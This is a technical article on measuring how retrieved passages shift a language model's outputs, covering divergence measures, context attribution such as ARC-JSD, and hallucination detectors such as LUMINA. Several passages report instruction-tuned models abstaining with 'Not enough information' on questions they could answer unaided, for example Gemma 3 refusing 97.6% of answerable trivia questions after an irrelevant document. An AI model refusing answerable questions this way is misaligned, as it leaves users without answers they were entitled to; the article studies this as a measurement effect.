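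The missing tokens matter most when a passage supplies a fact the model didn't know. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.6 with the passage and is not among the top 20 tokens without it. Dropping that token from the calculation discards the most important change. Treating its missing probability as zero makes KL(p1‖p0) infinite. Using a small made-up probability instead gives a finite result, but each tenfold reduction in that probability adds 1.38 nats.

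Another common method is to restrict both distributions to the same top tokens and rescale them to sum to one. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) points out that this gives a different quantity from the full KL, since it ignores the probability outside the chosen set. A safer method is to pool every token missing from either list into a single "other" category. Pooling never raises the KL, so it can't overstate the gap, but it may understate it badly. If the unlisted tokens together have 5% of the probability under p0 and the right answer has only 0.01%, the pooled category contributes about 1.5 nats where the true contribution is 5.2.

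Someone who runs the model directly can get a better estimate. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes the KL sum exactly for the top tokens and adds one token drawn at random from the rest, weighted so that the estimate is correct on average.

The software that runs the model also introduces differences. Price and colleagues compared two such programs, vLLM and SGLang, using the same small Qwen model in both. The output distributions differed enough that an ideal judge, given a single 500-token answer, could tell which program had produced it about 79% of the time. The difference grew with length, so it matters less for short answers.

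They also found that the probabilities a program gives when scoring an existing text do not always match those it used to generate the text. SGLang's scoring function gave zero probability to 37% of the answers that SGLang had generated. If p1 comes from generation and p0 from a scoring function, part of the gap may come from the software. The same program should compute both distributions in the same way, and running one prompt twice shows how large a gap appears when nothing has changed.

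### How the distances differ

KL(p1‖p0) is infinite if the passage makes possible an answer that had zero probability without it. KL(p0‖p1) is infinite if the passage reduces a possible answer's probability to zero. A language model's raw output gives every token some probability, so in practice the infinities come from truncation, rounding or estimates from a limited number of samples. JSD stays finite in these cases.

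Vakilian and colleagues use the square root of JSD, which is a true metric. Papers abbreviate both the divergence and its square root as "JSD", but a threshold of 0.2 on the square root is equivalent to a threshold of 0.04 on the divergence.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the Australia example it is 0.45. If someone draws one answer, from p0 or p1 with equal chance, the best possible guess about its source is wrong (1 − 0.45)/2 = 27.5% of the time. Total variation reaches 1 when the two distributions have no answers in common, and it can approach 1 quickly as answers get longer. KL can keep growing after total variation has levelled off.

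Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable order α:

D_α(p1‖p0) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ p1(x)^α p0(x)^(1−α)

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL(p1‖p0) as α approaches 1, where p1 and p0 are the model's output distributions with and without the context. Larger values of α give more weight to the answers whose probability rose by the largest factor. As α goes to infinity, the divergence depends only on the largest factor.

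All these measures treat "UK" and "United Kingdom" as different answers. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and Wasserstein distance can take their similarity into account. MMD uses a function k(x, y) that scores how alike two answers are, usually from numerical representations of their meaning:

MMD² = Σ_x Σ_y [p1(x) − p0(x)] [p1(y) − p0(y)] k(x, y)

Wasserstein distance depends on a chosen distance between each pair of answers. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn p0 into p1. If every two different answers are a distance of 1 apart, it equals total variation.

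Suppose a model without a passage gives "United Kingdom" a probability of 0.90, and "UK" and "France" 0.05 each. One passage swaps the probabilities of "United Kingdom" and "UK", and another those of "United Kingdom" and "France". For the last two rows of the table, "UK" and "United Kingdom" have a similarity of 0.95 and a moving cost of 0.05, while "France" has a similarity of 0 to both and a moving cost of 1.

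| Distance | Largest possible value | Swap with "UK" | Swap with "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, either direction (nats) | none | 2.457 | 2.457 |
| Rényi, α = 2 (nats) | none | 2.788 | 2.788 |
| JSD (nats) | 0.693 | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| MMD | depends on k | 0.269 | 1.202 |
| Wasserstein | the largest cost | 0.043 | 0.85 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the first passage, which changed the wording, from the second, which changed the answer. They rely on similarities that someone supplied, and a poor choice of similarities would hide a change in the answer. For example, numerical representations of words often place Canberra and Sydney close together because both are large Australian cities, so a distance built on them would make the move from a right answer to a wrong one look small. Another way to handle synonyms is to group answers by meaning before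 computing anything, as a method called SePer does.

### What counts as "without context"?

The usual baseline is the same prompt with the passage deleted, but deleting the passage can require other changes to the prompt. One example is *In RAG We Trust?*, the September 2026 tampering study in which a compressed Llama 3.1 8B abstained whenever the passages were irrelevant. Its strict prompt instructed the model to reply "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient. That instruction makes no sense without a context, so the prompt for the closed-book runs instructed the model to use its own knowledge.

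The closed-book runs scored six points higher than clean retrieval because of cases where the search had failed. With retrieved passages, the model failed to answer eight questions that it could answer without them. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

The study notes that its closed-book comparison is not strictly matched, because the instructions differed. It used only 37 distinct questions, all about well-known facts, and recorded answers rather than probabilities. Even so, a model that favours the right answer in one run and "Not enough information" in the other will show a large divergence, even though the passage is irrelevant to the question. Much of that divergence would come from the instruction. A better-matched pair would use a single instruction that makes sense with or without a passage.

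Even with matched instructions, almost any added text can move the output. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, measured this with added sentences that should make no difference. Five open models filled the blank with "he" or "she" in templates such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash." The researchers put another sentence in front, which either used a pronoun for the technician or was unrelated, such as "The sky is blue." They collected at least 200 answers per setting and estimated the probability of "she" from how often it appeared. They then calculated the KL divergence from the version with no added sentence and averaged it over the templates.

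The unrelated sentences shifted the answers somewhat, and the sentences with a pronoun for the other person shifted them more in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. In most cases the added pronoun also weakened or removed the correlation between the models' choices and gender stereotypes. Kumar and colleagues then tested whether the dependence on the other person's pronoun went beyond a general shift towards "he" or "she", and found that it did for 19% to 52% of template pairs, depending on the model.

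That last result is less reliable than the shifts. For GPT-OSS 20B, the test was positive for more than a quarter of pairs when the masculine option came first, but for only 3% when the feminine option did. The models were also right only 45% to 74% of the time when asked which of the two people the blank referred to. A model that wrongly links the blank to the technician may copy the technician's pronoun, so some of the shift may come from misreading the sentence.

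The size of these gaps also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before sampling. Kumar and colleagues used 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. A shift from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2) has a KL of 0.092 nats at a temperature of 1, and 0.192 at 0.5.

Even irrelevant text has an effect, so some methods, such as the hallucination detector LUMINA, use a random document as the baseline instead of an empty context. This removes much of the effect of having any passage in the prompt, but the result then depends on how the model reacts to random documents. Under the strict prompt in *In RAG We Trust?*, a random document would make the model abstain, so any passage that let it answer would show a large gap, even one that only repeated what the model already knew.

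A narrower comparison removes one sentence of the context at a time, as ARC-JSD does. It can locate the sentence an answer is based on, but it can miss repeated facts. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may barely change the output, although removing both would change the answer.

*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* compares the full context with shortened contexts instead of an empty one. Its reference is the prediction from up to 1,023 preceding tokens, and it computes the KL from that reference to the prediction from only the last token, the last two, and so on. A token's importance score is the drop in KL when the context is extended leftwards to include it. In a passage where an owl swoops through a dining room and a guest turns out to be "mortally afraid of birds", the tokens "owl" and "swoop" produce some of the largest drops for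 the word "birds".

The method uses KL because a text often has several plausible continuations, and the log probability of the actual next word ignores the others. Its scores depend on the order in which tokens enter the context. A token's score reflects only what it adds beyond the words after it, so an early mention of the owl would score low if a later one had already made "birds" likely. A score is negative when a longer context temporarily moves the prediction away from the reference.

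Researchers also choose how to shorten the context. Context length probing cuts the text; the stated reason is that the models tested had been trained on chunks that began at arbitrary points in a document. Vakilian and colleagues leave the text in place and block the model's access to the earlier tokens, so the remaining tokens keep their original positions.

They also found that the amount of context a prediction seems to need depends on the threshold. When they accepted a Jensen–Shannon distance of up to 0.2 from the full-context prediction, a short stretch of recent text was usually enough. At 0.1, many more predictions needed nearly the whole text, especially in the shorter documents.

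## What does a large gap show about a model's reliance on its context?

A gap above zero means, by definition, that the model's output probabilities depend on the added passage. To find out whether a larger gap means stronger reliance, researchers need to compare the gap with other evidence of reliance. They have mostly used the answers the model then gives and human labels for the words or sentences that matter.

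### Persuasion and susceptibility

Du and colleagues' persuasion score, KL(p1‖p0), is computed for one context and one question. Averaging it over contexts gives the susceptibility score of the entity in the question. If Slovenia has a high susceptibility score, contexts in general easily change the model's answers about it.

In the formal definition, p0 is the average of the answer distributions for every possible context, weighted by each context's probability. Suppose the two Australian passages are the only possible contexts and are equally likely. Then p0 is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), and each passage has a persuasion score of 0.463 nats, so the susceptibility score is also 0.463 nats. This score equals the drop in entropy, from 0.857 to 0.394 nats. The two are equal because p0 is defined as this average, so the equality is not evidence that the model updates as a Bayesian would.

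To test the scores, Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as "capital of", from the YAGO database of facts. For each relation, they used 600 short contexts and 100 entities, half real and half invented by GPT-4. A third of the contexts were plain statements, a third began with a word such as "Definitely", and a third were negations. They asked each question in two open forms and two yes-no forms, and tested six Pythia research models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

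The 6.9-billion-parameter model then wrote an answer after each context. If the persuasion score measures reliance, it should be higher for contexts whose answer the model adopted than for contexts after which it kept its original answer. The difference was statistically significant in 59% of the relations for open questions, but in only 34% for yes-no questions.

The 59% is decent support for a score computed from a single token, but the test found no clear difference in many relations. Du and colleagues call the yes-no result surprising and suggest that single words may be responsible, for example if "not" in the context makes the model more likely to answer "No" whatever the statement is about. Having only two possible answers may also contribute, since the model's preferred answer can flip with a tiny gap when the two are nearly equally likely.

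The clearest result is that relevant contexts tend to have higher persuasion scores than irrelevant ones. Du and colleagues counted a context as relevant if it mentioned the entity in the question. Depending on the model, relevant contexts scored significantly higher for 95–100% of open questions and 83–100% of yes-no questions, and the difference grew with model size. But a context can be relevant in this sense and still be false, such as "The capital of Slovenia is Oz" for a question about Slovenia.

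Tone also affected the scores, mainly for yes-no questions, where contexts with "Definitely" usually scored higher than plain ones. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, adding "Definitely" or "not" affected the scores on these questions more than whether the context mentioned the right entity. Negation changed the scores significantly for most questions, but raised some and lowered others. So even in this controlled setting, a large gap may come from a single word rather than the fact stated in the context.

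The susceptibility score should be lower when the model has more parametric knowledge of an entity. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones in 73 of the 122 relations with open questions, and in 61 with yes-no questions. The smallest model showed no such difference, perhaps because it had learned too little about the real entities. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the rank correlation was only −0.23. Entities with frequent mentions rarely had high scores, while those with few mentions could have high or low ones.

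### Words that depend on the context

Translation allows a stricter test, because annotators can mark the words that a translator can't get right without the preceding sentences. Sarti and colleagues used 650 English–French examples, of which 250 are film-subtitle translations with ambiguous pronouns and 400 are handcrafted examples with ambiguous pronouns or nouns. They tested KL, two measures that use only the probability of the word produced, and a saliency measure, which uses gradients to estimate what share of the input's influence on a word comes from the context.

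The two single-word measures did well on examples where the model needed the context to find the right word. They did worse on the full set, especially for ambiguous nouns. KL divergence did at least as well, which suggests that changes among the less likely words also reflect how much the model relies on the context. Saliency did poorly, so the context's overall share of influence is not a good guide to which words depend on it.

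The human labels are an imperfect standard because they mark words that should depend on the context, and a model may get those words right without it. After training on examples with context, the larger of two OpusMT models chose the right pronoun in 83% of the subtitle examples. It needed the context to do so in 58% of the examples and was right without it in the other 25%, which Sarti and colleagues attribute to tendencies such as defaulting to the masculine. A low KL on one of those 25% would count as an error against the labels, even though it would correctly show that the model didn't rely on the context.

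Sarti and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary Wikipedia text, where the model sometimes relied on context and translated incorrectly as a result. In one example, a mob of market women forces the king and Madam Elizabeth back to Paris, and "they" is the subject of the next sentence. Without the first sentence, the model correctly used "ils", the pronoun for a mixed group. With it, the model used the feminine "elles", and the method traced the change to the market women. The gap correctly showed that the model was using its context, even though the context made the translation worse.

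### Sentences that an answer depends on

A system that cites its sources needs to know which sentence in the context led to an answer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use a method called ARC-JSD to find it:

1. The model writes an answer with the full context.
2. The method removes one sentence from the context and runs the model on the same answer again.
3. It computes the JSD between the two next-token distributions at every token and adds up the results.
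4. It repeats this for each sentence, and selects the one with the largest total.

The tests of ARC-JSD used three question-answering benchmarks in which annotators had marked the supporting sentences. The contexts averaged 5 sentences in the easiest benchmark and 94 in the hardest. The main tests used four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On average, ARC-JSD picked a marked sentence about 10.7% more often than earlier methods did, and it ran up to three times as fast. It was also more accurate than earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B.

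ContextCite, an earlier method, removes random groups of sentences and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the answer's probability. With 32 such runs, it takes less computation than ARC-JSD on long contexts, where removing each sentence in turn may take 94 runs, but it is less accurate. Li and colleagues also tried replacing JSD with KL, total variation, Wasserstein distance and MMD, and found that JSD gave the best balance between accuracy and computation.

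This is stronger evidence than the persuasion results, because ARC-JSD has to pick one sentence out of dozens. When it picked a marked sentence, the model's answer was also nearly always correct, in up to 99.3% of cases as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. That figure depends on the benchmarks, whose contexts come from Wikipedia, so the sentence with the answer is usually true and relying on it usually gives the right answer. If someone had altered the sentence, ARC-JSD could have identified it just as well, and the answer would have been wrong.

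Within an answer, most of the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls on a few tokens. In "A mosquito has two wings", the largest value is on "two". In a sentence that names Amos and Wilfrid Ayre as the founders of a shipyard, the largest values are on "Am", "Wil", "Ay" and "re". The tokens that complete "Amos" and "Wilfrid" have smaller values, presumably because a model can finish those names without the passage once they have begun.

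*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in detecting hallucinations, which in RAG are statements that the retrieved documents contradict or do not support. A detector that looks for a small gap at each token will wrongly flag the end of "Wilfrid", because the earlier tokens already contain the evidence from the document. CORTEX compares a model's internal representations with and without the documents, and also tracks how information from the documents passes through the preceding tokens. This reduced false alarms. The gap at one token is therefore a poor measure of how much that token depends on the passage, but adding up the gaps over the whole answer mostly avoids this problem.

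Li and colleagues suggest that if no sentence reaches 0.02 bits, the system should report that it used no evidence from the context. They take this to mean that the model either answered from parametric knowledge or received irrelevant passages. The context may also repeat the fact, a case that ARC-JSD can miss.

Some systems have no access to the model's probabilities and can only check whether the answer changes when they remove a document. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, prove that a changed answer implies a substantial KL if the model was confident. Suppose the model always outputs its most likely token, and gives that token a probability of at least 1 − ε when all the documents are present. If removing a document puts another token in first place, the original token can have a probability of at most one half, so it has lost at least ½ − ε. Pinsker's inequality, a standard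 result that turns such a loss into a minimum divergence, then gives

KL ≥ 2(½ − ε)²

With ε = 0.1, the KL at that step is at least 0.32 nats. The KL can also be that large when the answer doesn't change, so a test that only compares answers will miss some documents that influenced the model.

Faizan and Alharthi give a worked example in which seven documents influenced the model's output without being cited, and one cited document had little influence. The count of seven partly reflects their threshold for influence, which was the median score of the documents for each question unless that fell below a fixed minimum. The method therefore tends to label about half of the documents influential, whatever their scores are.

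### When irrelevant text causes the largest shift

The persuasion experiments used Pythia models without instruction tuning (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). In newer instruction-tuned models, irrelevant text can have a larger effect than relevant text.

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout (which they call Llama4-17B) and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions from each of four datasets. They gave each model a relevant document, a distracting one on a similar topic, a random one retrieved for another question, or none. They compared the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, the numbers from which the model computes the probabilities of its first answer token.

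Yeh and Li found that random documents moved the hidden state furthest from its no-document position, while relevant documents moved it relatively little. They also trained a simple classifier to tell the states apart. For Gemma 3 on trivia questions, the average distance to the classifier's boundary was 0.78 when separating random documents from no document, and 0.31 when separating relevant documents from no document.

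The large shifts coincided with refusals to answer. Given a random document, the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 abstained on 97.6% of the trivia questions it could answer unaided. The base version, which had no instruction tuning, abstained on only 3.8% of the questions it could answer unaided and answered 89.4% correctly. The large shift from random documents mostly disappeared in base models, which fits the Pythia results and suggests that instruction tuning caused the reversal. The effect was weaker in the other two models, which still answered about a third or more of the easy trivia questions correctly after reading a random document.

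Yeh and Li measured hidden states rather than output probabilities, and a distance between hidden states does not translate directly into KL. But a switch from the right answer to a refusal does produce a large KL, and would do so under the strict prompt in *In RAG We Trust?*. The output then depends on the document but not on any fact in it, so the large gap is not a sign that the model found useful evidence.

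Yeh and Li's results for relevant documents, which shift the model's hidden state only slightly, are harder to interpret. A small shift makes sense on easy questions, because the document supports the answer the model would have given anyway. On hard questions, which the model could not answer without a document, Yeh and Li interpret the small shift as a sign that relevant documents often fail to influence the model enough. But the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 answered 65.2% of the hard trivia questions correctly when given a relevant document. Its answers to those questions must have changed, so a small shift in the hidden state can accompany a large change in the output.

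The effect of random text also depends on what else is in the prompt. When Yeh and Li added three random documents to a relevant one, the hidden state stayed close to where it was with the relevant document alone, and Gemma 3's accuracy on easy trivia questions fell from 90.4% to 87.7%. A gap measured for one document in isolation may therefore be very different from that document's effect among others.

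### A small gap as a warning

If a model should be using the passages in its context, a small gap may be a sign that it is making things up. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) builds a hallucination detector on this idea. The detector computes two scores at each token of an answer.

The external score measures reliance on the passages. It is the MMD between the next-token distribution with the retrieved passages and the distribution with random ones. The internal score is meant to measure reliance on parametric knowledge. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and it is possible to read off a provisional prediction after each one. The internal score is higher when the provisional predictions settle on the final token only in the late layers, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign that the model is adding information of its own. The hallucination score for a token is

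λ × internal score − (1 − λ) × external score

with λ set to 0.5. The score for an answer is the average over its tokens.

To check that the scores measure what they should, Yeh and colleagues derived four hypotheses and tested them on four models: two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The t-statistic is the difference between two group averages divided by its standard error.

| Hypothesis | t-statistics |
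|---|---|
| The external score is higher for answers written with retrieved passages than for answers written without them | 73 to 94 |
| The external score is higher for summaries than for answers to questions | 6 to 28 |
| The internal score is higher without retrieved passages than with them | 91 to 109 |
| The internal score is higher for text written from structured data than for summaries | 8 to 16 |

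The tests supported all four hypotheses in every model, but with more than 65,000 tokens per test, even a small difference is statistically significant. If the tokens were split evenly between the two groups, a t-statistic of 6 would correspond to a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, and one of 94 to about 0.74. The tests also treat tokens from the same answer as independent observations, which exaggerates the significance. The first and third hypotheses, which concern whether passages are present or absent, have solid support. The evidence that the scores track finer differences in reliance is weaker.

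Yeh and colleagues then tested detection on two sets of answers with labelled hallucinations. RAGTruth covers question answering, summaries and text written from structured data, and HalluRAG covers question answering. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen answer without hallucinations. ReDeEP is an earlier detector that also combines an external and an internal score, and the entropy method uses only the model's average uncertainty.

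| Model | RAGTruth: LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy | HalluRAG: LUMINA | ReDeEP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

LUMINA is usually the best of the three, but its lead over plain entropy is sometimes negligible. The HalluRAG figures are also uncertain because the test set appears to be small. The precision and recall that Yeh and colleagues report for it are consistent with about 79 answers per model, of which only 10 to 20 were hallucinated.

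On RAGTruth, part of the score may reflect the type of task. Under the second and fourth hypotheses, the scores differ between tasks, so if models hallucinate more on some tasks than others, a detector can do well by recognising the task. Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating each task separately. They also found that the two scores worked better together than either did alone, so these results are not evidence that the gap works by itself.

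In *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025) compute the MMD between the hidden states of the prompt and those of the response, and treat a larger distance as a sign of hallucination. A larger distance has the opposite meaning in LUMINA because LUMINA measures how much the output changes when the passages change, while this method measures how far the response is from the prompt.

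The results varied widely across datasets. For the same Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, Oblovatny and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94 on questions about short Wikipedia passages, but only 0.53 to 0.60 on news summaries (0.5 is chance). The method also requires labelled examples to select which parts of the model to read the hidden states from. When they used SNLI, a general dataset of contradictory sentence pairs, for this selection, Mistral 7B's AUROC on the Wikipedia questions was 0.86. With MNLI, a similar dataset, it fell below chance to 0.41.

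### When the passage is false

LUMINA is based on the conjecture that an answer is more likely to be a hallucination if the internal score is much higher than the external one. For this conjecture, Yeh and colleagues assume that the retrieved passages are relevant and "correct and sufficient" for answering the question. They also have in mind tasks that a model cannot complete from parametric knowledge alone, such as summarising a news article.

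Under those conditions, a small gap is a reasonable warning sign, because the model did not use good evidence that it needed. If the passage is false, the same small gap may mean that the model was not misled. Suppose a model gives its preferred city a probability of 0.95, another city 0.03, and all other answers 0.02. It then reads a passage naming the second city. The probabilities might barely change, to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, or they might shift to match the passage, to 0.05, 0.93 and 0.02.

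| Passage | Preferred answer without it | Preferred answer with it | KL(p1‖p0) (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, names Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | 3.05 | Error corrected |
| True, names Canberra | Sydney | Sydney | 0.03 | Evidence ignored |
| False, names Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | 3.05 | Model misled |
| False, names Sydney | Canberra | Canberra | 0.03 | Error resisted |

Judged by whether the answers are true, a detector that flags small gaps gets the first two cases right and the last two wrong. But hallucination in RAG is usually defined as unfaithfulness to the retrieved passage. By that definition, the detector is right to flag the fourth case, because the correct answer, "Canberra", contradicts a false passage.

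Yeh and colleagues relaxed their assumption by deleting up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved passages and adding some of the original sentences to the random passages. Detection stayed fairly stable for three of the four models and fell noticeably for Llama 2 13B. But deleting sentences only makes a passage less complete, so it tests the assumption that the passages are sufficient, not that they are correct.

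In an error analysis, GPT-5 sorted 50 sound answers that LUMINA had wrongly flagged, and attributed 24% of the errors to poor documents. Many of these documents were irrelevant or too vague to answer the question. The answering model had either said that it could not answer or used its own knowledge, and LUMINA scored both kinds of response as likely hallucinations.

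## Can benefit and harm be expressed as two divergences and compared?

The exact formula for a passage's average benefit, KL(q‖p0) − KL(q‖p1), requires the true distribution q, which a deployed system does not have. Xu, Pang and colleagues propose a different pair of divergences that does not require q. They intend one to measure the benefit of the retrieved passages and the other to measure the harm, so that a system could compare the two and decide, token by token, whether to trust the passages. They set out a first version of the theory in *Unveil the Duality of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) and presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025.

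### Inferring the concept behind a text

The theory's main derivation comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which tries to explain why a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The paper assumes that every training document comes from a hidden "concept". The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a simple text generator that moves at random between unseen states and produces a token in each. In the concept for biographies, for example, a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation.

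To predict the next word of such a document, a model has to infer the concept behind it. It can use the same skill on a prompt. From "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it can infer that a nationality follows each name, and complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt and θ any other concept. For an average example O, the log of the ratio between the probabilities that the two concepts give it is

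E[log p(O|θ)/p(O|θ*)] = KL(p_prompt‖p(·|θ*)) − KL(p_prompt‖p(·|θ))

If this is negative, the weight of θ relative to θ* shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. KL(p_prompt‖p(·|θ*)) is small because the examples come from θ*, but it is not zero because a list of unrelated people does not read like a normal biography. Xie and colleagues bound this mismatch by a constant and prove that if every other concept differs from θ* by more than the mismatch, the model's top answer converges to the best possible one.

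In their setting the right answer comes from θ* by construction, so a model that follows the prompt is also right. Nothing guarantees this for a retrieved passage. (Even in their own synthetic data, Xie and colleagues found settings in which models did better with no examples than with a few.)

### Replacing the examples with passages

Xu and colleagues apply this derivation to RAG. The prompt now contains a list R of n retrieved passages and the prefix, which is the text written so far. They assume that the passages share one "retrieved concept", z*, and they write the with-context distribution as an average over all concepts:

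p1(x) = Σ_z p(x | R, prefix, z) p(z | R, prefix)

By Bayes' rule, the weight of a concept z relative to z* is the ratio of their prior probabilities multiplied by exp(v(z)), where

v(z) = log [p(R, prefix | z) / p(R, prefix | z*)]

The next step treats the passages as nearly independent draws from p_R, the distribution that a language model would learn if it trained on the retrieved passages alone. Leaving out constants, this gives

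v(z) ≈ −n [KL(p_R‖p(·|z)) − KL(p_R‖p(·|z*))]

Here p(·|z) is the model's distribution over passages under the concept z. Xu and colleagues call KL(p_R‖p(·|z)) the benefit, or "distribution completion", and KL(p_R‖p(·|z*)) the detriment, or "distribution contradiction". The terms "completion" and "contradiction" are less likely to mislead, because neither quantity is a change in log score or accuracy.

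Suppose, for example, that under the concept "Canberra is the capital of Australia", 90% of passages name Canberra, 5% name Sydney and 5% name neither. Under the concept "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the figures for the two cities swap. If a search returns passages in the first set of proportions, z* is the Canberra concept. The contradiction is zero, because z* fits the passages perfectly, and the completion for the Sydney concept is 2.457 nats. On average, each passage therefore divides the relative weight of the Sydney concept by about 12, and five passages divide it by more than 200,000.

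If the search instead returns passages in the second set of proportions, most of them false, z* is the Sydney concept. The contradiction is again zero and the completion is again 2.457 nats, this time for the Canberra concept. Under the theory, the false pages have the same "benefit" as the true ones and no "detriment".

So completion minus contradiction measures the model's reliance on the passages, or how strongly they pull it towards the concept behind them. Xu and colleagues describe the effect similarly in an appendix, where they say that the share of retrieved knowledge in the output grows as the difference grows.

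This set-up makes two assumptions that are doubtful for real systems. The first is that all the retrieved text comes from a single concept, which is false when a search returns three pages naming Canberra and two naming Sydney. The second is that the language model averages over concepts in a Bayesian way, which a real model may not do.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the Bayesian assumption by checking the martingale property. Its example is a drug trial in which a model sees the results of 50 patients and generates results for 50 more. The generated results add no evidence, so the model's prediction for a given patient, averaged over all the results it could generate, should be the same as if it had generated none.

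Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three synthetic tasks and concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The property held over short runs of invented data, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. The tests used data whose order carries no information, and the models are now old, so the results give reason to doubt the theory's starting point but don't establish how a current model combines passages.

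### The perfect passage

Xu and colleagues justify calling the completion a benefit by considering a perfect retrieved passage. In that case, p_R approaches the true distribution, so the distance from p_R to the model's own knowledge is also the model's distance from the truth. A larger distance then means that the passage can add more to the model's knowledge.

This assumption is sound for perfect passages. It is like assuming q = p1, under which KL(p1‖p0) equals the expected benefit, except that here the retrieved text replaces the truth. But the formula still uses p_R when the passage is false, and the completion then measures how far the model's knowledge is from a false claim.

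The contradiction is supposed to cover that case. Xu and colleagues interpret a difference between p(·|z*) and p_R as the model's resistance to the passages' content. They take stronger resistance to mean that the model is more confident in its own knowledge, and therefore that the passages could do more harm.

But a false passage does no harm if the model resists it. It does the most harm when the model readily accepts it, and the contradiction is then small. The contradiction is large when the model resists a true passage, even though nothing is wrong with the passage.

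Elsewhere in the appendices, Xu and colleagues treat the contradiction as a training loss. They argue that RAG is a form of learning in which the retrieved text serves as the "ground truth", and that lowering the loss brings the output closer to that text. On this account, a low contradiction suggests that the output is faithful to the retrieved text, whether or not the text is correct.

The first version of the paper defines the terms much more clearly. Retrieval is a benefit when the model is wrong without it and right with it, and a detriment in the reverse case. This matches the usual meaning of the words, but it depends on the right answer, which appears in neither divergence. The theorems would therefore have to link this definition to the divergences.

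### Three theorems

The theorems use two distances between next-token distributions, each of them a sum of absolute differences and so twice the total variation:

- D is the distance between p1 and the next-token distribution of the retrieved text, p_R(x).
- M is the distance between p1 and p0, which makes it one more measure of the gap.

Theorem 1 puts bounds on D. Let Φ be the part of p1 that comes from concepts other than z*, and let ‖Φ‖ be its total probability. The theorem states that

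‖Φ‖ − √(2 × contradiction) ≤ D ≤ ‖Φ‖ + √(2 × contradiction)

and that Φ shrinks as the completion rises above the contradiction.

According to Theorem 2, these bounds imply that completion minus contradiction is "approximately positively correlated" with 1/D. The closer the output is to the retrieved text, the more the benefit is supposed to exceed the detriment.

By Theorem 3, benefit outweighs detriment if D is smaller than M, meaning that the output with passages is closer to the retrieved text than to the model's unaided output. Detriment outweighs benefit if D is larger, and the two are equal if D = M. A system could then judge at each token whether the passages help more than they harm, without knowing the answer.

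### Checking the derivation

The following objections come from working through the paper's equations with small examples that anyone can recompute, not from a published critique.

**The two divergences do not vary with the token.** Completion and contradiction are both sums over possible passages, and neither depends on the next token x, so both stay fixed for the whole answer once the search has returned its results. Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question that asks for the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize and the year (Wole Soyinka, 1986). If retrieval corrected the name but made the model get the year wrong, the passages would help at one token and harm at another, but neither divergence would change between them. D does change from token to token, so neither divergence can be correlated with it within an answer.

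The full expression for v(z) includes a position-specific term, the probability of the prefix under each concept. The proof removes this term by arguing that it is bounded by a constant. This argument assumes that each token has a probability above some minimum c₁, but the proof applies the same minimum to the entire prefix. For a prefix of 20 tokens, the minimum would be c₁²⁰, so the supposed constant grows rapidly with the length of the answer. The bound also limits only how large the ratio between the two prefix probabilities can be. The ratio could still be very small, and then v(z) would be far from the approximation.

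**The contradiction may never exceed the completion.** The natural reading of z* is the concept that best explains the retrieved passages. The best explanation of a set of passages is the concept whose distribution has the smallest divergence from p_R. But that divergence is the contradiction, and the completion is the same divergence for some other concept, so

KL(p_R‖p(·|z*)) ≤ KL(p_R‖p(·|z)) for every z

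On this reading, detriment can never outweigh benefit. Xie and colleagues would not object, since they want the concept behind the prompt to prevail over other concepts. But a theory of when retrieval does harm needs to include the case where detriment is greater.

If we chose z* differently, the contradiction might be larger. That would only show that a different concept explains the passages better, which has nothing to do with whether they are true. The completion also has a separate value for each concept z, so it is unclear which value the theorems compare with the contradiction.

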